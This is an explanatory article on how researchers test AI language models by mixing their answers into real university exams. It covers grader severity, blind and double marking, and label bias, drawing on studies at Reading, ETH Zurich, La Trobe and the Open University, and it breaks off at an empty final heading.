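# Evaluating AI on university examinations: blind grading, agreement between graders and correction for grader severity

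## Exam marks and the errors graders introduce

To evaluate AI on university examinations, researchers have an AI system answer real exam questions and ask human graders to mark the answers, often mixed with students' work. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), which learns from text and writes its answers in prose. The researchers then compare the marks, and might find that the AI averaged 66 and the students 62. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on the graders, who differ in strictness, disagree about the same answer and shift their standards as they work. Statisticians began measuring these errors in the 1880s, on Latin prose and civil service papers, and AI researchers can use methods from the research that followed.

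*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites national surveys in which 92% of UK undergraduates were using generative AI and 88% had used it in preparing assessed work. A department that sets essays therefore needs to know what mark an LLM would get for one. University exams are also useful to AI researchers because the questions come from people who teach the subject, the marks already have a meaning outside AI research, and students' answers to the same exam provide a human comparison.

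Many AI tests don't use graders because their questions have an answer key, and anyone who applies the key to a multiple-choice test gets the same score. *Quantifying marker agreement*, an article from the examinations body Cambridge Assessment, places marking on a continuum from completely objective, as with multiple choice, to subjective, as with a long essay that gets a single overall mark. Two questions from Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, show that questions on the same topic can fall at different points on this continuum. One asks students to explain the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. A grader can check whether the answer covers the setup, the purpose and the meaning of a pass. The other asks whether current AI models pass the test. This question has no single right answer, so students earn credit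 for taking a clear position and defending it, and a grader has to judge how well they did so.

### How universities mark

A script is one candidate's written answer, or set of answers, as a grader receives it. The grader, also called a marker, rater or examiner, is whoever assigns the mark. Many graders work from a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each level. Challen and Zilles use three levels. On their Turing test question, a student meets the first criterion by volunteering that the test involves an interrogator, a human and a machine, communicating only by text, and partially meets it by naming some of the participants. Other rubrics leave more to the grader's judgment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders scored each essay from 0 to 10 on each of five dimensions and on overall quality. Because a score such as 7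 has no fixed meaning without an example, they first read two essays with suggested scores and reasons.

Often only one person marks a script. In double marking, two graders mark the same script, and the marking is blind if the second cannot see the first mark. Blind double marking takes some preparation because examiners write on scripts. For *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, researchers removed every mark and annotation from June 2004 examination scripts in English and Classical Greek before assistant examiners marked them.

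Moderation takes less work because someone checks only a sample of the marked scripts for consistency. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* describes school examinations in which an examiner's marks must stay within a set range, called the "tolerance", around a senior examiner's marks. A check like this can catch a grader who is harsh throughout, but it will usually miss a single bad mark because that script is probably not in the sample. The student assignments that Corsi and colleagues collected each have a single moderated mark, so the team had to take its figures for agreement between human graders from other published studies.

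### Grading scales

UK universities mark out of 100 and group the results into classes. A First is 70 and above, an upper second (2:1) is 60–69, a lower second (2:2) is 50–59, a Third is 40–49, and below 40 is a fail. Readers used to American percentages tend to misread these marks. A 68 is a good mark, two short of a First. Graders also use only part of the scale. At the three universities that Corsi and colleagues studied, staff could award only certain fixed marks, 17 of them at Cambridge and Nottingham and 32 at Manchester Metropolitan. The averages ranged from 62.5 to 68.0. At Nottingham the standard deviation, a measure of how far marks typically lie from the average, was only 6.8, so a difference of a few marks is large.

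American institutions mostly use letter grades. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) traces the A–F scale to the 1920s, when teachers began to give up percentages because research had found them unreliable, and reports that more than 80% of US schools had adopted the scale by the 1940s. Some instructors grade on a curve, which means they fix the share of each grade in advance and assign grades by rank. In his textbook *Educational Psychology*, the psychologist Daniel Starch reprinted the grades from Harvard's elementary courses, which averaged 7% A, 20% B, 42% C, 21% D and 7% E, roughly the distribution that a curve imposes.

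A curve cancels a grader's strictness as long as one grader marks the whole class, because taking five marks off everybody leaves the order unchanged. But it also makes each grade depend on who else is in the class. The same script may earn an A in a weak class and a B in a strong one, and if researchers add strong AI scripts before the instructor applies the curve, some students' grades will fall.

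### The mark equation and the grader effects

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of test scores, treats every score as a true score plus error. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, write it as X = T + E. All the grader's faults are inside E. For studies that compare two groups of scripts it helps to take one of them out:

mark = script quality − grader severity + error

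Severity is a grader's consistent tendency to give lower marks than other graders for the same work. It is positive for a strict grader, negative for a lenient one and zero for the average grader. The error term is whatever remains, such as the effect of a misread sentence or a grader's personal reaction to one argument, and it should average out to zero over many scripts.

The usual definition of script quality is older than the theory. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, quote it from an 1888 paper by the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth. He defined the true value of a piece of Latin prose as the central mark that equally competent judges would give it, just as a physicist averages several weighings of the same object. Unlike the physicist, an examiner has no better instrument for checking the average. Edgeworth wrote that "in intellectual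 ponderation we have no atomic balance." Quality in the equation therefore means the consensus of competent graders. If all of them overrate fluent prose, then fluent prose counts as quality, and nobody can detect this from the marks.

Severity is one of several grader effects, the systematic ways a grader influences a mark. Starch's textbook gives a clear example from Cornell University, where one teacher taught the first semester of a year-long course and another taught the second. The first exempted 12.5% of the class from the final examination and the second exempted 37.7%, although the students were mostly the same. Starch also reports a larger gap at the University of Missouri, where one professor gave an A to 55% of his students and another to 1%. This is weaker evidence of a difference in severity, because the two professors taught different subjects to different students and some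 of the gap may have been deserved.

Central tendency is the bunching of marks towards the middle of the scale, so that weak work gets too much and strong work too little. Corsi and colleagues had three LLMs mark 761 psychology assignments that university staff had already marked, and all three overvalued the weakest and undervalued the strongest. Any imperfect grader would show a little of this pattern, since the scripts the staff ranked highest include some that they overmarked. Halo occurs when a grader marks several criteria separately but lets an overall impression pull the marks together. For example, an essay that is a pleasure to read but cites no evidence might get 8 out of 10 for style, for argument and for evidence. LLMs write fluently, so halo would tend to raise their marks.

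Drift is a change in a grader's standards over time. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) quotes the writing teacher Peter Elbow, who noticed that he got better at spotting mistakes every year while each new class was as unskilled as the last. He therefore found more faults per page and was tempted to conclude that students were getting worse. Standards can also drift within one pile of scripts, which matters if the AI's answers are all at the bottom.

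### How severity can favour the AI

Suppose that the AI's scripts and the students' scripts are equally good, and that grader A would give each of them 66 marks while grader B, who is stricter, would give each 60. A marks 75% of the AI scripts and 50% of the student scripts, and B marks the rest.

- AI average: 0.75 × 66 + 0.25 × 60 = 64.5
- Student average: 0.50 × 66 + 0.50 × 60 = 63.0

The AI's 1.5-mark lead comes entirely from the grading. In general, such a lead equals the gap in severity multiplied by the difference in the shares, here 6 × (0.75 − 0.50). When marks are as closely bunched as Nottingham's, 1.5 marks is more than a fifth of a standard deviation, and it would lift an average of 69 into the First class.

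Grading more scripts reduces the random errors, but with the same split of scripts the 1.5-mark error would remain even after ten thousand of them, and would look more convincing. Hiding from A which scripts the AI wrote does not remove it either. The researchers can give A the same share of both kinds of script, or estimate the 6 marks and subtract them.

### Edgeworth, Starch and Elliott

Edgeworth wanted to know how far success in a competitive examination depended on which examiner marked the work. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), he first tested the idea that judgments scatter like measurements by asking people to guess his weight. The average of 96 guesses was 10 stone 11 pounds (151 pounds), which was correct. His best data on marks came from 400 pieces of English composition, each marked by two examiners. He squared the difference between each pair of marks, averaged the squares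 and took the square root, which gave 67 marks, or 30% of the average mark of 227.

Some of that discrepancy was severity, which Edgeworth called the "personal equation". One examiner's marks were about 20 higher than the other's throughout. Removing this constant gap means subtracting its square (67² − 20² ≈ 64²), which reduces the discrepancy only from 30% to 28% of the average mark. Severity therefore accounted for little of the discrepancy in an individual candidate's marks. It matters more in an AI study, which compares averages. Over 400 scripts, the random discrepancy of 64 shrinks by a factor of 20, the square root of 400, to about 3 marks, while the severity gap stays at 20.

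When 28 highly competent examiners marked a single piece of Latin prose, the discrepancy was 20% of their average mark. Edgeworth applied the lowest error he had observed, 15%, to an examination in which 171 people competed for 50 government clerkships. He estimated that about 7 of the 50 posts would have gone to other candidates if a different but equally competent set of examiners had done the marking. For the India Civil Service examination, he estimated that 8% of the successful candidates would have lost their places.

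His papers seem to have had little influence. Clauser and colleagues found no references to them in the early literature on test theory, and the problem reached American schools through experiments by Starch and Edward Elliott. In 1912, as Brimi recounts, they sent the same two English papers to 200 schools and got 142 usable sets of marks back. The marks for a single paper spread over as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100, and 22 teachers failed a paper that the student's own teacher had passed. Starch and Elliott expected mathematics to go better. It went worse, as the probable errors that Brookhart and colleagues list make plain (half of all marks fall within one probable error of the centre):

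| Subject | Teachers | Probable error, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| English (1912), two papers | 142 | 4.0 and 4.8 |
| Geometry (1913), one paper | 138 | 7.5 |
| History (1913), one paper | 122 | 7.7 |

One explanation they offered for the geometry result was that some teachers marked the script down for looking untidy and others ignored its appearance (reported by Meadows and Billington). They concluded that the variation was "a function of the examiner and of the method of examination" (quoted by Challen and Zilles) and had nothing to do with the subject.

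Because each teacher marked only one script, a low mark could have come from a severe teacher or from an ordinary one who disliked that script, and the data could not separate the two. Edgeworth had preferred two examiners on many papers for this reason. Starch came closer to that design in 1913 by having 10 instructors mark the same 10 freshman English papers. Of a total probable error of 5.4 points, differences in the teachers' standards accounted for 1.0, differences in the weight they gave to elements such as content and form for 2.1, and inability to distinguish papers of similar merit for 2.2.

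Brookhart and colleagues, however, count three early studies that found teachers fairly consistent, and a 40-point range among 142 graders reflects only the highest and lowest marks. Organising the grading also helped. A letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* describes College Board readers who worked side by side for several days under common instructions and read every paper near the pass line twice. But training does not guarantee agreement. When Brimi repeated the experiment, 73 teachers from one district, all trained in the same scheme, gave the same essay marks ranging from 50 to 96.

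### Which remedy addresses which error

Blind grading, in which graders do not know who or what wrote a script, addresses bias against particular groups of scripts but not a grader's general severity. The mark equation has no separate term for this bias. If a grader takes three marks off anything that looks like a machine's work, correcting for that grader's general severity would leave most of the bias in place.

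Agreement statistics measure the error graders introduce but don't remove it, and they differ in what they count as disagreement. If one grader gives every script exactly 20 marks more than another does, their agreement is perfect by a measure of consistency but poor by a measure of absolute agreement.

The simplest correction for grader severity is the standardised mark, which expresses each mark relative to the same grader's average and spread. Adjusting for spread also undoes some central tendency. The method assumes that the graders received scripts of similar quality on average. If one grader happened to get better scripts, the correction will wrongly lower their marks as if the grader had been lenient.

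## Putting AI answers into a real university examination

Before graders can mark an AI system's answers, researchers have to choose an exam, prompt a model, decide which of its answers to hand in, tidy them and mix them with students' scripts. Each step can raise or lower the AI's marks. Two studies describe the steps in detail. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to five psychology exams at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) submitted answers by GPT-4o and o1-preview in an algorithms course at ETH Zurich. OpenAI released these three models in 2023 and 2024 and has since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the marks are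 out of date, but researchers can still use the procedures.

### Choosing the exam

The Reading team could use only online exams for which it could bring in paid graders to mark the extra scripts, and it included every exam that qualified. In three of the five exams, students had two and a half hours to answer four questions out of six, writing up to 200 words on each. The other two asked for one 1,500-word essay within eight hours. Students worked at home and could use their course materials, books and the internet. Home exams suit an AI study because nobody has to copy out a model's answers by hand in an exam hall. However, the students are unsupervised, which complicates later comparisons with human work.

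The ETH exams were take-home too, with two weeks for four exercises. Each exercise asked for an algorithm and a formal proof that it is correct and efficient. The staff wrote new exercises and checked that no ready-made solution was easy to find online, because a model's training data may include published problems and their solutions.

A new exam question can still be a reworded version of an old one. One ETH exercise recast a well-documented problem about logical formulas as a problem about circuits, with "clause" renamed "intermediate wire". o1-preview gave a strong solution, while GPT-4o struggled. Ding and colleagues suspected that o1-preview was drawing on solutions it had seen, so they tried both models on a misstated textbook exercise for which they could find no solution. On one part, o1-preview wrote an argument that read well but was not logically coherent. That fits their suspicion,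 but one faulty exercise isn't enough to determine how much of the model's exam mark came from memory.

### Prompting and length

The Reading team used one fixed prompt for each type of exam, asking GPT-4 to answer the question in a given number of words and to cite academic literature without including a reference list. In testing, GPT-4 wrote too much when the prompt gave the true limit of 200 words, so the team asked for 160. Essays were too short, so the team asked for 2,000 words to get 1,500. When GPT-4 stopped early, the team typed "Please continue your response" and joined the two or three pieces without adding a transition.

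*Evaluating the performance of 3 large language models in higher education* compared the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2024 and 2026, and found that they still have trouble keeping to word counts above 1,000. If researchers ignore this, an essay may lose marks for being too short even though the model could have written more.

At ETH, the prompts contained the problem statement and a plain request for a logically consistent solution with the necessary steps. The models did not get the lecture notes, which the students had. Where an exercise depended on a result from the notes, the team supplied that result and had the model summarise it first. Ding and colleagues say that such simple prompting gives a realistic lower bound on what the models could do.

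A study from La Trobe University in Australia gives an idea of how much marks might rise with better prompts. In *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health*, Wani, Liem and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4 with the whole task at once, section by section, and section by section with the marking rubric. Its reports reflecting on a work placement scored 53, 70 and 80 respectively. The 27-mark rise is nearly three degree classes, though part of it may be luck because there was only one script per prompt.

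### Selecting answers

The Reading team invented 33 students. In the short-answer exams, the first student answered questions 1 to 4, the second answered 2 to 5, and so on, returning to question 1 after question 6. An exam with 16 AI scripts therefore needed 64 answers to six questions, or ten to eleven different answers to each. The team produced them with GPT-4's "regenerate" button and discarded none, so the marks reflect the model's ordinary output, including its weaker answers.

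At ETH, a member of the teaching team who did no grading put each exercise to each model three times and submitted the best answer. If a model's marks on repeated attempts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the best of three attempts will average about 0.85*s* above the mean. For *s* = 10 points, selection adds 8.5 points to each exercise and so to the exam as a whole. The gain is smaller if the person choosing sometimes fails to pick the best answer. Someone who teaches the course can probably tell a sound proof from a merely plausible one, but a student who needs the model's help often can't. Selection therefore weakens the case, based on the simple prompts, for calling the results a "lower bound".

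Wani and colleagues considered submitting many AI answers to the same question but decided against it. When they repeated a prompt within one ChatGPT account, earlier answers influenced later ones, and when they used separate accounts, the answers were so alike that a grader could have spotted them. The Reading team also worried about similar answers, which was one reason it kept the number of AI scripts low.

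### Editing

Both teams made small changes before submission. The Reading team deleted the reference lists that GPT-4 sometimes added against instructions and varied the heading styles from essay to essay. One question needed more help. It asked students to find a well-designed object, provide a picture and explain the design. The researchers chose a revolving door with push plates and found the picture themselves, then asked GPT-4 to explain why the door was well designed.

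The ETH team cut repeated problem statements and unnecessary headings, turned bullet points into paragraphs and removed passages of reasoning that came before the model's solution. Such edits keep graders from recognising the AI by its layout, but the text they mark is no longer wholly the model's. Removing the reasoning is the edit most likely to affect marks, because a grader might have deducted points for a false start.

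Researchers can also influence an AI's answers through prompting, without editing the text. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal* (Mehta, Haddad and colleagues, 2025), people with various levels of medical training kept refining their prompts to Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot built on GPT-4, until its answers were fuller and met the medical school's standards. The researchers made no manual edits, but the answers still reflect a good deal of human judgment about what a good answer looks like.

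### Accounts and the share of AI scripts

For the exams at Reading, the university's IT staff created an account for each of the 33 invented students. The team assigned the accounts to different years of study so that no student appeared to be taking incompatible modules. Two of the researchers then submitted the answers manually near the end of each exam. Graders received these scripts in the same way as any others.

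AI scripts made up about 5% of each pile, the most that two people could submit live and the extra graders could cover. Other studies used much larger shares. For *Bob or Bot*, Richards, Waugh and colleagues (2024) gave each grader five ChatGPT scripts and ten student scripts from computer science modules at the Open University, a British distance-learning university.

| Study | Model | AI scripts | Student scripts | AI share |
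|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarfe and colleagues | GPT-4 | 63 | 1,134 | 5% |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1-preview | 4 | 256 | 2% |
| Richards and colleagues | ChatGPT | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Bing Chat (GPT-4) | 20 | 48 | 29% |
| Wani and colleagues | GPT-4, o1-preview | 18 | 15 | 55% |

When AI writes only a small share of the scripts, the pile resembles a normal exam and barely changes a grader's impression of what the class can do. If a third of the scripts are fluent AI answers, a grader who judges scripts partly against each other may become stricter with the rest. But in a small class, a small share means very few AI scripts. Reading's final-year module, with 42 students, had three.

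### Approval, consent and debriefing

Graders who know that some scripts are AI-written may start looking for them, so the Reading and ETH teams told them nothing until the marking was over. This meant testing the graders' professional judgment without asking them first. At Reading, the head of the university's ethics committee reviewed the full protocol and classed the study as quality assurance, which does not need a research ethics submission. The team then got unanimous approval from the pro vice chancellor for education, the teaching and learning deans, the co-chairs of a teaching subcommittee and the head of school. The team did not need the graders' consent. Only a few other people knew about the study, including the staff who arranged the extra graders and created the accounts.

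After analysing the data, the researchers invited all the graders to two sessions, chaired by the head of school, to explain the study and hear their views. None of the graders had known about the study beforehand. Scarfe and colleagues describe them as very supportive, though a grader who objected might not have said so in front of the head of school.

The ETH graders had more say, because the team told them about the experiment after the grading and asked permission to use the results. All of them agreed. Asking afterwards is fairer to graders than not asking at all, but refusals could bias the results. Graders who gave a bad AI proof a high mark have the most reason to refuse, and if they withdrew, the remaining results would make graders look more careful than they were.

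At La Trobe, an ethics committee approved the study, and prospective graders received information and consent forms before marking. This was easier to arrange because the student scripts were old and nobody's degree depended on the new marks. In a live exam, one argument for not telling graders about the AI answers is that a forewarned grader may accuse an innocent student. A later Open University study asked graders to flag any script they suspected. NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that after training, graders caught more AI answers but also flagged more genuine student answers. In a live exam, unlike a research exercise, a false accusation can start a misconduct case.

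### GPT-4's marks at Reading

Academic staff and trained PhD students at Reading marked the scripts without seeing candidates' names. Where a module had several graders, they first marked a few scripts together and agreed on the grades. As in any other year, graders could flag a script if they suspected misconduct or poor academic practice. They flagged 4 of the 63 AI scripts, leaving 94% unflagged, and only two of those flags mentioned AI.

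In four of the five modules, the AI scripts had a higher median mark than the students' scripts, usually in the upper second or First range. The average lead was just over half a class, or about five marks, and in one first-year module it was close to a full class.

Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts would outperform the same number of student scripts. They calculated this by resampling. For each module, they randomly drew as many student scripts as there were AI scripts and checked whether the AI scripts had the higher median mark. They repeated this 100,000 times per module, drawing from all the students each time. The AI median was higher in nearly every draw in four modules, but in only 19% of draws in the final-year module. The overall figure is roughly the plain average of the five results, which would give the module with three AI scripts as much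 weight as the one with 16.

The 83.4% figure compares medians, which exaggerate a lead, so it should not be read as the chance that an AI script beats a student's script. Suppose a quarter of students score above the AI's median, so that one student picked at random beats it 25% of the time. The median of 15 random students beats it only if at least eight of them do, which happens less than 2% of the time, so the AI wins 98% of draws. With three students per draw and the same marks, it would win only 84%. The chance therefore depends on the number of scripts as well as on their quality. Scarfe and colleagues also report that 16% of student scripts scored higher than the AI's median on the same module, a simpler figure that avoids this problem.

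The resampling also varies only the students and keeps the AI's median the same in all 100,000 draws, so the result doesn't reflect how much another batch of GPT-4 answers might have differed. This omission is modest with 16 scripts but serious with three, and the final-year result could easily have come out differently.

The grade comparison leaves out the four flagged scripts. To measure the quality of GPT-4's answers, the researchers should have kept all 63 scripts and graded the flagged ones on their merits. We can't tell whether that would raise or lower the AI's marks, because graders flagged some scripts for seeming too good and others for references that seemed not to exist. To measure what a cheating student could expect, the researchers should have counted the penalty. If the flagged scripts had each received zero and the rest had averaged 68, the mean over all 63 would fall by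 about four marks, which is most of the AI's lead, though the median would hardly move.

Most scripts got a mark from only one grader. A moderator checked the overall level of the marks, read a random sample of scripts and reviewed those that had failed or that a grader had flagged. Without a second independent mark, the results can't show how far two graders would have disagreed about an AI script. Differences in severity could also have favoured either side, since chance may have sent more of a module's 16 AI scripts to a lenient grader or to a strict one. Severity probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because the AI led by about five marks, and in four modules, while the uneven split between graders A and B in the earlier example gave it only 1.5 marks.

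### Level of study

Scarfe and colleagues note that the final-year result is consistent with a weakness in abstract reasoning, but they don't draw a strong conclusion from only three scripts. The essay format is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-4 outscored the students in a second-year essay exam with 14 AI scripts. Better evidence on how the level of study affects AI performance comes from the Open University.

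Richards and colleagues ran what they call a dual-anonymous marking exercise on end-of-module assessments from four computer science modules, 90 scripts in all. Every ChatGPT script for the undergraduate modules passed, scoring more than 40%, and all those for the introductory module earned a distinction, which requires more than 85%. None of ChatGPT's postgraduate scripts reached the 50% needed to pass. The groups are small, with five AI scripts per grader, but the difference between the introductory and postgraduate results is too large to be explained by a few unusual marks.

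The university followed this up between March and July 2024 with a study of many more subjects. According to NCFE, 43 graders marked 944 scripts answering 59 questions. The Association of Colleges, which represents English further education colleges, says the answers came in sets of 16, ten by students and six by AI. The AI answers passed on 58 of the 59 questions. The exception asked for an activity plan, required students to apply specific module material and had unambiguous marking guidance. The AI answers did best at the lowest level, equivalent to the end of school, and their marks fell at each of the three levels above it. These marks are not directly comparable with Reading's because the graders knew they were looking for AI, and a grader who suspects an answer is by AI may mark it down.

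GPT-4-era models did not outscore students everywhere, even on first-year work. *ChatGPT versus human essayists* (Revell et al., 2024) compared AI essays on Old English poetry with essays by first-year students at Oxford. The AI essays averaged 60.46 and the students' essays 63.57, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The graders also tried to tell which essays were AI-written. The contrast with the Reading result could be due to differences in subject and students, or to the graders' awareness that some essays might be AI-written.

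### Marks on algorithm proofs at ETH

The exams in ETH's third-year course are a harder test than the short psychology answers. The graders were PhD students and former students from the top 10% of earlier classes. They drafted a grading scheme for the lecturers to review and marked the exercises, and PhD-level graders then reviewed the marks in a second round. This is more thorough than Reading's sampling, but it is not blind double marking because the second round reviewed existing marks.

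The table gives each model's mark out of 100 and the share of the class that it outscored.

| Exam | Pass mark | GPT-4o | Outscored | o1-preview | Outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (134 students) | 50 | 46 | 18% | 62 | 36% |
| Second (122 students) | 60 | 56 | 6% | 92 | 58% |

GPT-4o missed the pass mark by four points in both exams. o1-preview passed both, and its 92 in the second put it above the median student. The percentiles are a useful check on the raw marks, because GPT-4o's mark rose by ten points from the first exam to the second while its rank fell. The second exam was easier, and the students' marks rose by more. On one exercise, more than three quarters of the students got full marks.

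Each model had one script per exam, made up of four exercises, so a single bad exercise could lower its score considerably. In the first exam, both models took the same wrong approach to an exercise on locating points in a plane and scored poorly on it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that results based on only eight exercises could vary a lot.

GPT-4o failed even with the best of three answers. Its typical answers would probably have scored lower, which strengthens the conclusion that it fell short. Selection makes o1-preview's first result less secure. If selection added 8.5 points, a typical script would have scored about 53, just above the pass mark. The model's second result was 32 points above the pass mark, too far for any likely effect of selection to turn it into a fail.

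In their comments, the graders noted unjustified claims, which sound plausible but lack proper support, in seven of GPT-4o's eight exercises and three of o1-preview's. The grading scheme did not always deduct points for these claims, so a mark of 92 does not mean that 92% of the proof was rigorous. The comparison with students still stands because the same scheme applied to them.

### Students who may have used AI

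Neither Reading nor ETH supervised its students, and both teams accept that some may have used AI. In the simplest case, a share *u* of students hand in AI answers and earn the AI's average mark, while the rest work alone. Then:

observed gap = (1 − *u*) × gap between the AI and unaided students

If 20% of Reading's students had done this, the five-mark lead would correspond to a lead of 6.25 over unaided students. On this reasoning, student cheating hides part of the AI's advantage. Ding and colleagues also argue that competition from AI-assisted students makes o1-preview's results more impressive. Scarfe and colleagues are more cautious, noting that students who edit AI text may make it worse than the original, or better by correcting its mistakes. If some students earned lower marks with AI than they would have alone, the AI's lead over unaided students would be smaller than it looks.

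Comparing the AI's mark with the pass mark avoids most of this difficulty. o1-preview scored 62 against a pass mark of 50, and the meaning of that comparison does not depend on who wrote the students' scripts, provided that the staff did not base the pass mark on the results.

Student use of AI is now a bigger problem for anyone repeating these studies. In spring 2026, the economist Roberto Serrano gave his class at Brown University a take-home midterm for the first time. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes it as a closed-book exam on the honour system, designed to take two hours, which students had eleven hours to complete. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, reports that the average was 96, compared with averages from the 60s to the 80s in earlier years, and that nearly half the class scored 100. Serrano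 sees no plausible explanation except massive cheating, and he voided the exam. If he is right, a researcher who had added AI scripts to the students' scripts would have found little or no gap in scores, because the students' scripts would also have been largely AI work.

One solution is to use student answers written before LLMs were available. Mehta and colleagues took ten retired essay questions from a medical school and, for most of them, five such answers. They added two AI answers to each set and paid ten expert graders $100 each to mark one set, without telling them that any answers came from AI. The AI scored as well as or better than the students on most questions. A supervised exam would also provide a clean comparison, but the students would lack the books and time that home exams allow.

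### Marking old student scripts again

The La Trobe study, published in March 2026, is a good argument for paying graders to mark old student scripts again instead of using the original marks. For each of five tasks in digital health and health information management, the subject coordinators chose three student scripts from 2023–24, one with a high mark (above 80%), one medium and one low. A research assistant formatted the AI scripts to look like student work and mixed them in. For each task, one grader who had not marked the students originally marked all the scripts, so the grader's severity applied equally to the AI and student work.

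| Task | GPT-4, by prompt | o1-preview | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital health design | 56, 60, 69 | 63 | 81 |
| Business case | 62, 68, 67 | 64 | 82 |
| Reflective report | 53, 70, 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Database programming | 17, 47, 49 | 56 | 100 |
| Clinical coding quiz | 32 | 32 | 87 |

The models are from 2023 and 2024, although the paper was published later. The best student beat every AI script on four of the five tasks, but this is a demanding comparison because the coordinators had picked that student for a high mark. An average of the three students would not represent the class either, because the coordinators chose them to cover the range of marks.

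The reflective report is the only task on which the AI came out ahead. GPT-4 scored 80, and the best of the three students scored 70 on the second marking. But one of those students should have had an original mark above 80, so at least one good script lost more than ten marks. This happened even though the study's rules called for a second expert to review the whole task whenever the old and new marks differed by that much. On the original marks, the best student would have been slightly ahead of GPT-4.

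## What blind grading hides from graders, and what still shows

The graders at Reading, at ETH and in the later Open University study all marked scripts without knowing who had written them, but only the Open University graders knew that some of the answers came from AI. Researchers can hide at least five things from graders, and hiding each one protects against a different bias.

| What graders don't know | Bias this reduces | How researchers hide it |
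|---|---|---|
| The candidate's identity | Favour or prejudice towards particular students | Candidate numbers, typed copies of handwritten answers |
| Whether a person or an AI wrote the script | Higher or lower marks because of the source | One format for all scripts, shuffled order |
| Another grader's mark | Staying close to a mark already given | Clean copies without marks or comments |
| The hypothesis | Marking towards the expected result | A neutral description of the task |
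| The existence of the study | Unusual care, or a hunt for AI scripts | Submission through the normal exam system |

### The candidate's identity

The main evidence that identity affects marks comes from experiments in which researchers tell graders something irrelevant about a student. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 such experiments, with 1,935 graders in total. Graders were given information such as students' ethnic background, physical attractiveness, educational difficulties or earlier results. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, and it did not differ significantly between types of information or between university and primary school work.

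If every grader in an experiment marks the same essay, the standard deviation measures how much graders differ on that essay. If it were 5 marks, the average effect would be 1.8 marks, slightly more than the AI gained from uneven severity in the earlier example of graders A and B.

These experiments don't measure what happens when a university switches to anonymous marking. A tutor may still recognise a student's topic or a sentence from an earlier draft, so candidate numbers probably remove less bias in a seminar of 12 than in a lecture course of 300. In an AI study, candidate numbers also stop tutors from noticing unfamiliar names. In a small class, graders with a class list could easily have spotted Reading's 33 invented students.

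Handwriting can identify a candidate too, and it affects marks directly. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) cites research by Briggs (1980) and by Klein and Taub (2005) showing that messy handwriting lowers marks for content, even when graders are told to judge only the substance. Many universities have returned to supervised pen-and-paper exams because of AI. Researchers who use those exams will have to type out the students' answers so that the AI's scripts aren't the only typed ones. The typist should copy every spelling mistake, because correcting them would raise the students' marks. ETH avoided the problem because its students had to typeset their solutions.

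The order of the scripts also matters. Schaus and Ronval describe contrast effects, in which an average script gets a higher mark right after weak scripts and a lower one after strong scripts. If researchers shuffle the pile separately for each grader, these effects should affect AI and student scripts alike. Shuffling also keeps the AI's answers from being grouped together, where their similarities would be easier to see.

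### Labels on the script

Researchers can measure how much the source matters by showing people the same text under different labels. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by humans and by an LLM. Researchers told 255 of them that the advice was AI-generated and 245 that it was human-written, regardless of who wrote it. The average quality rating was 3.91 for advice labelled as human and 3.60 for advice labelled as AI, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. Under both labels, people rated the LLM's advice higher than the human advice, with overall averages of 4.05 and 3.46.

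The experiment varied the label and the true source separately, so its results allow a rough estimate of how a comparison would change if the labels were accurate. The LLM led by 0.59 points when both kinds of text carried the same label. If the AI label lowers the scores of both kinds of text by the same 0.31 points, accurate labels would have cut that lead to 0.28, or roughly half.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no label. The labels had no reliable overall effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, although readers thought stories labelled human had taken far longer to write. With about 85 people per label, a simple comparison of two groups would miss an effect of 0.26 standard deviations more often than not, so this result does not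 contradict the advice experiment. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, review earlier research in which AI labels lowered people's opinions of paintings, music and news headlines.

None of these people were grading exams. A rubric leaves less room for a label to influence the mark, but a grader may feel more entitled than a reader of short stories to punish AI use. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* describes research by Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson in which lecturers, especially in the humanities, took marks off for AI use. One argued that a student who can produce the same quality without AI is more capable and deserves the higher grade. The lecturers changed their minds when the researchers pointed out that the assessment rules allowed AI if students declared it.

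Without labels, graders can prefer AI answers to students' answers. Stockholm University's *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?* summarises research in which teachers from four humanities and social science departments marked answers to home exam questions without knowing the source. ChatGPT's answers earned a high passing grade, and the teachers were more critical of the students' answers.

Researchers who use machine graders should hide the source of each answer from them too. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) analyzed 23,652 reviews by six AI reviewers of 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The versions of each paper differed only in the statement about how its authors had used AI. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement attributed all the work to AI than when it reported no AI use. Statements that reported help with writing, coding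 or research made no significant difference.

### Labels on the grade

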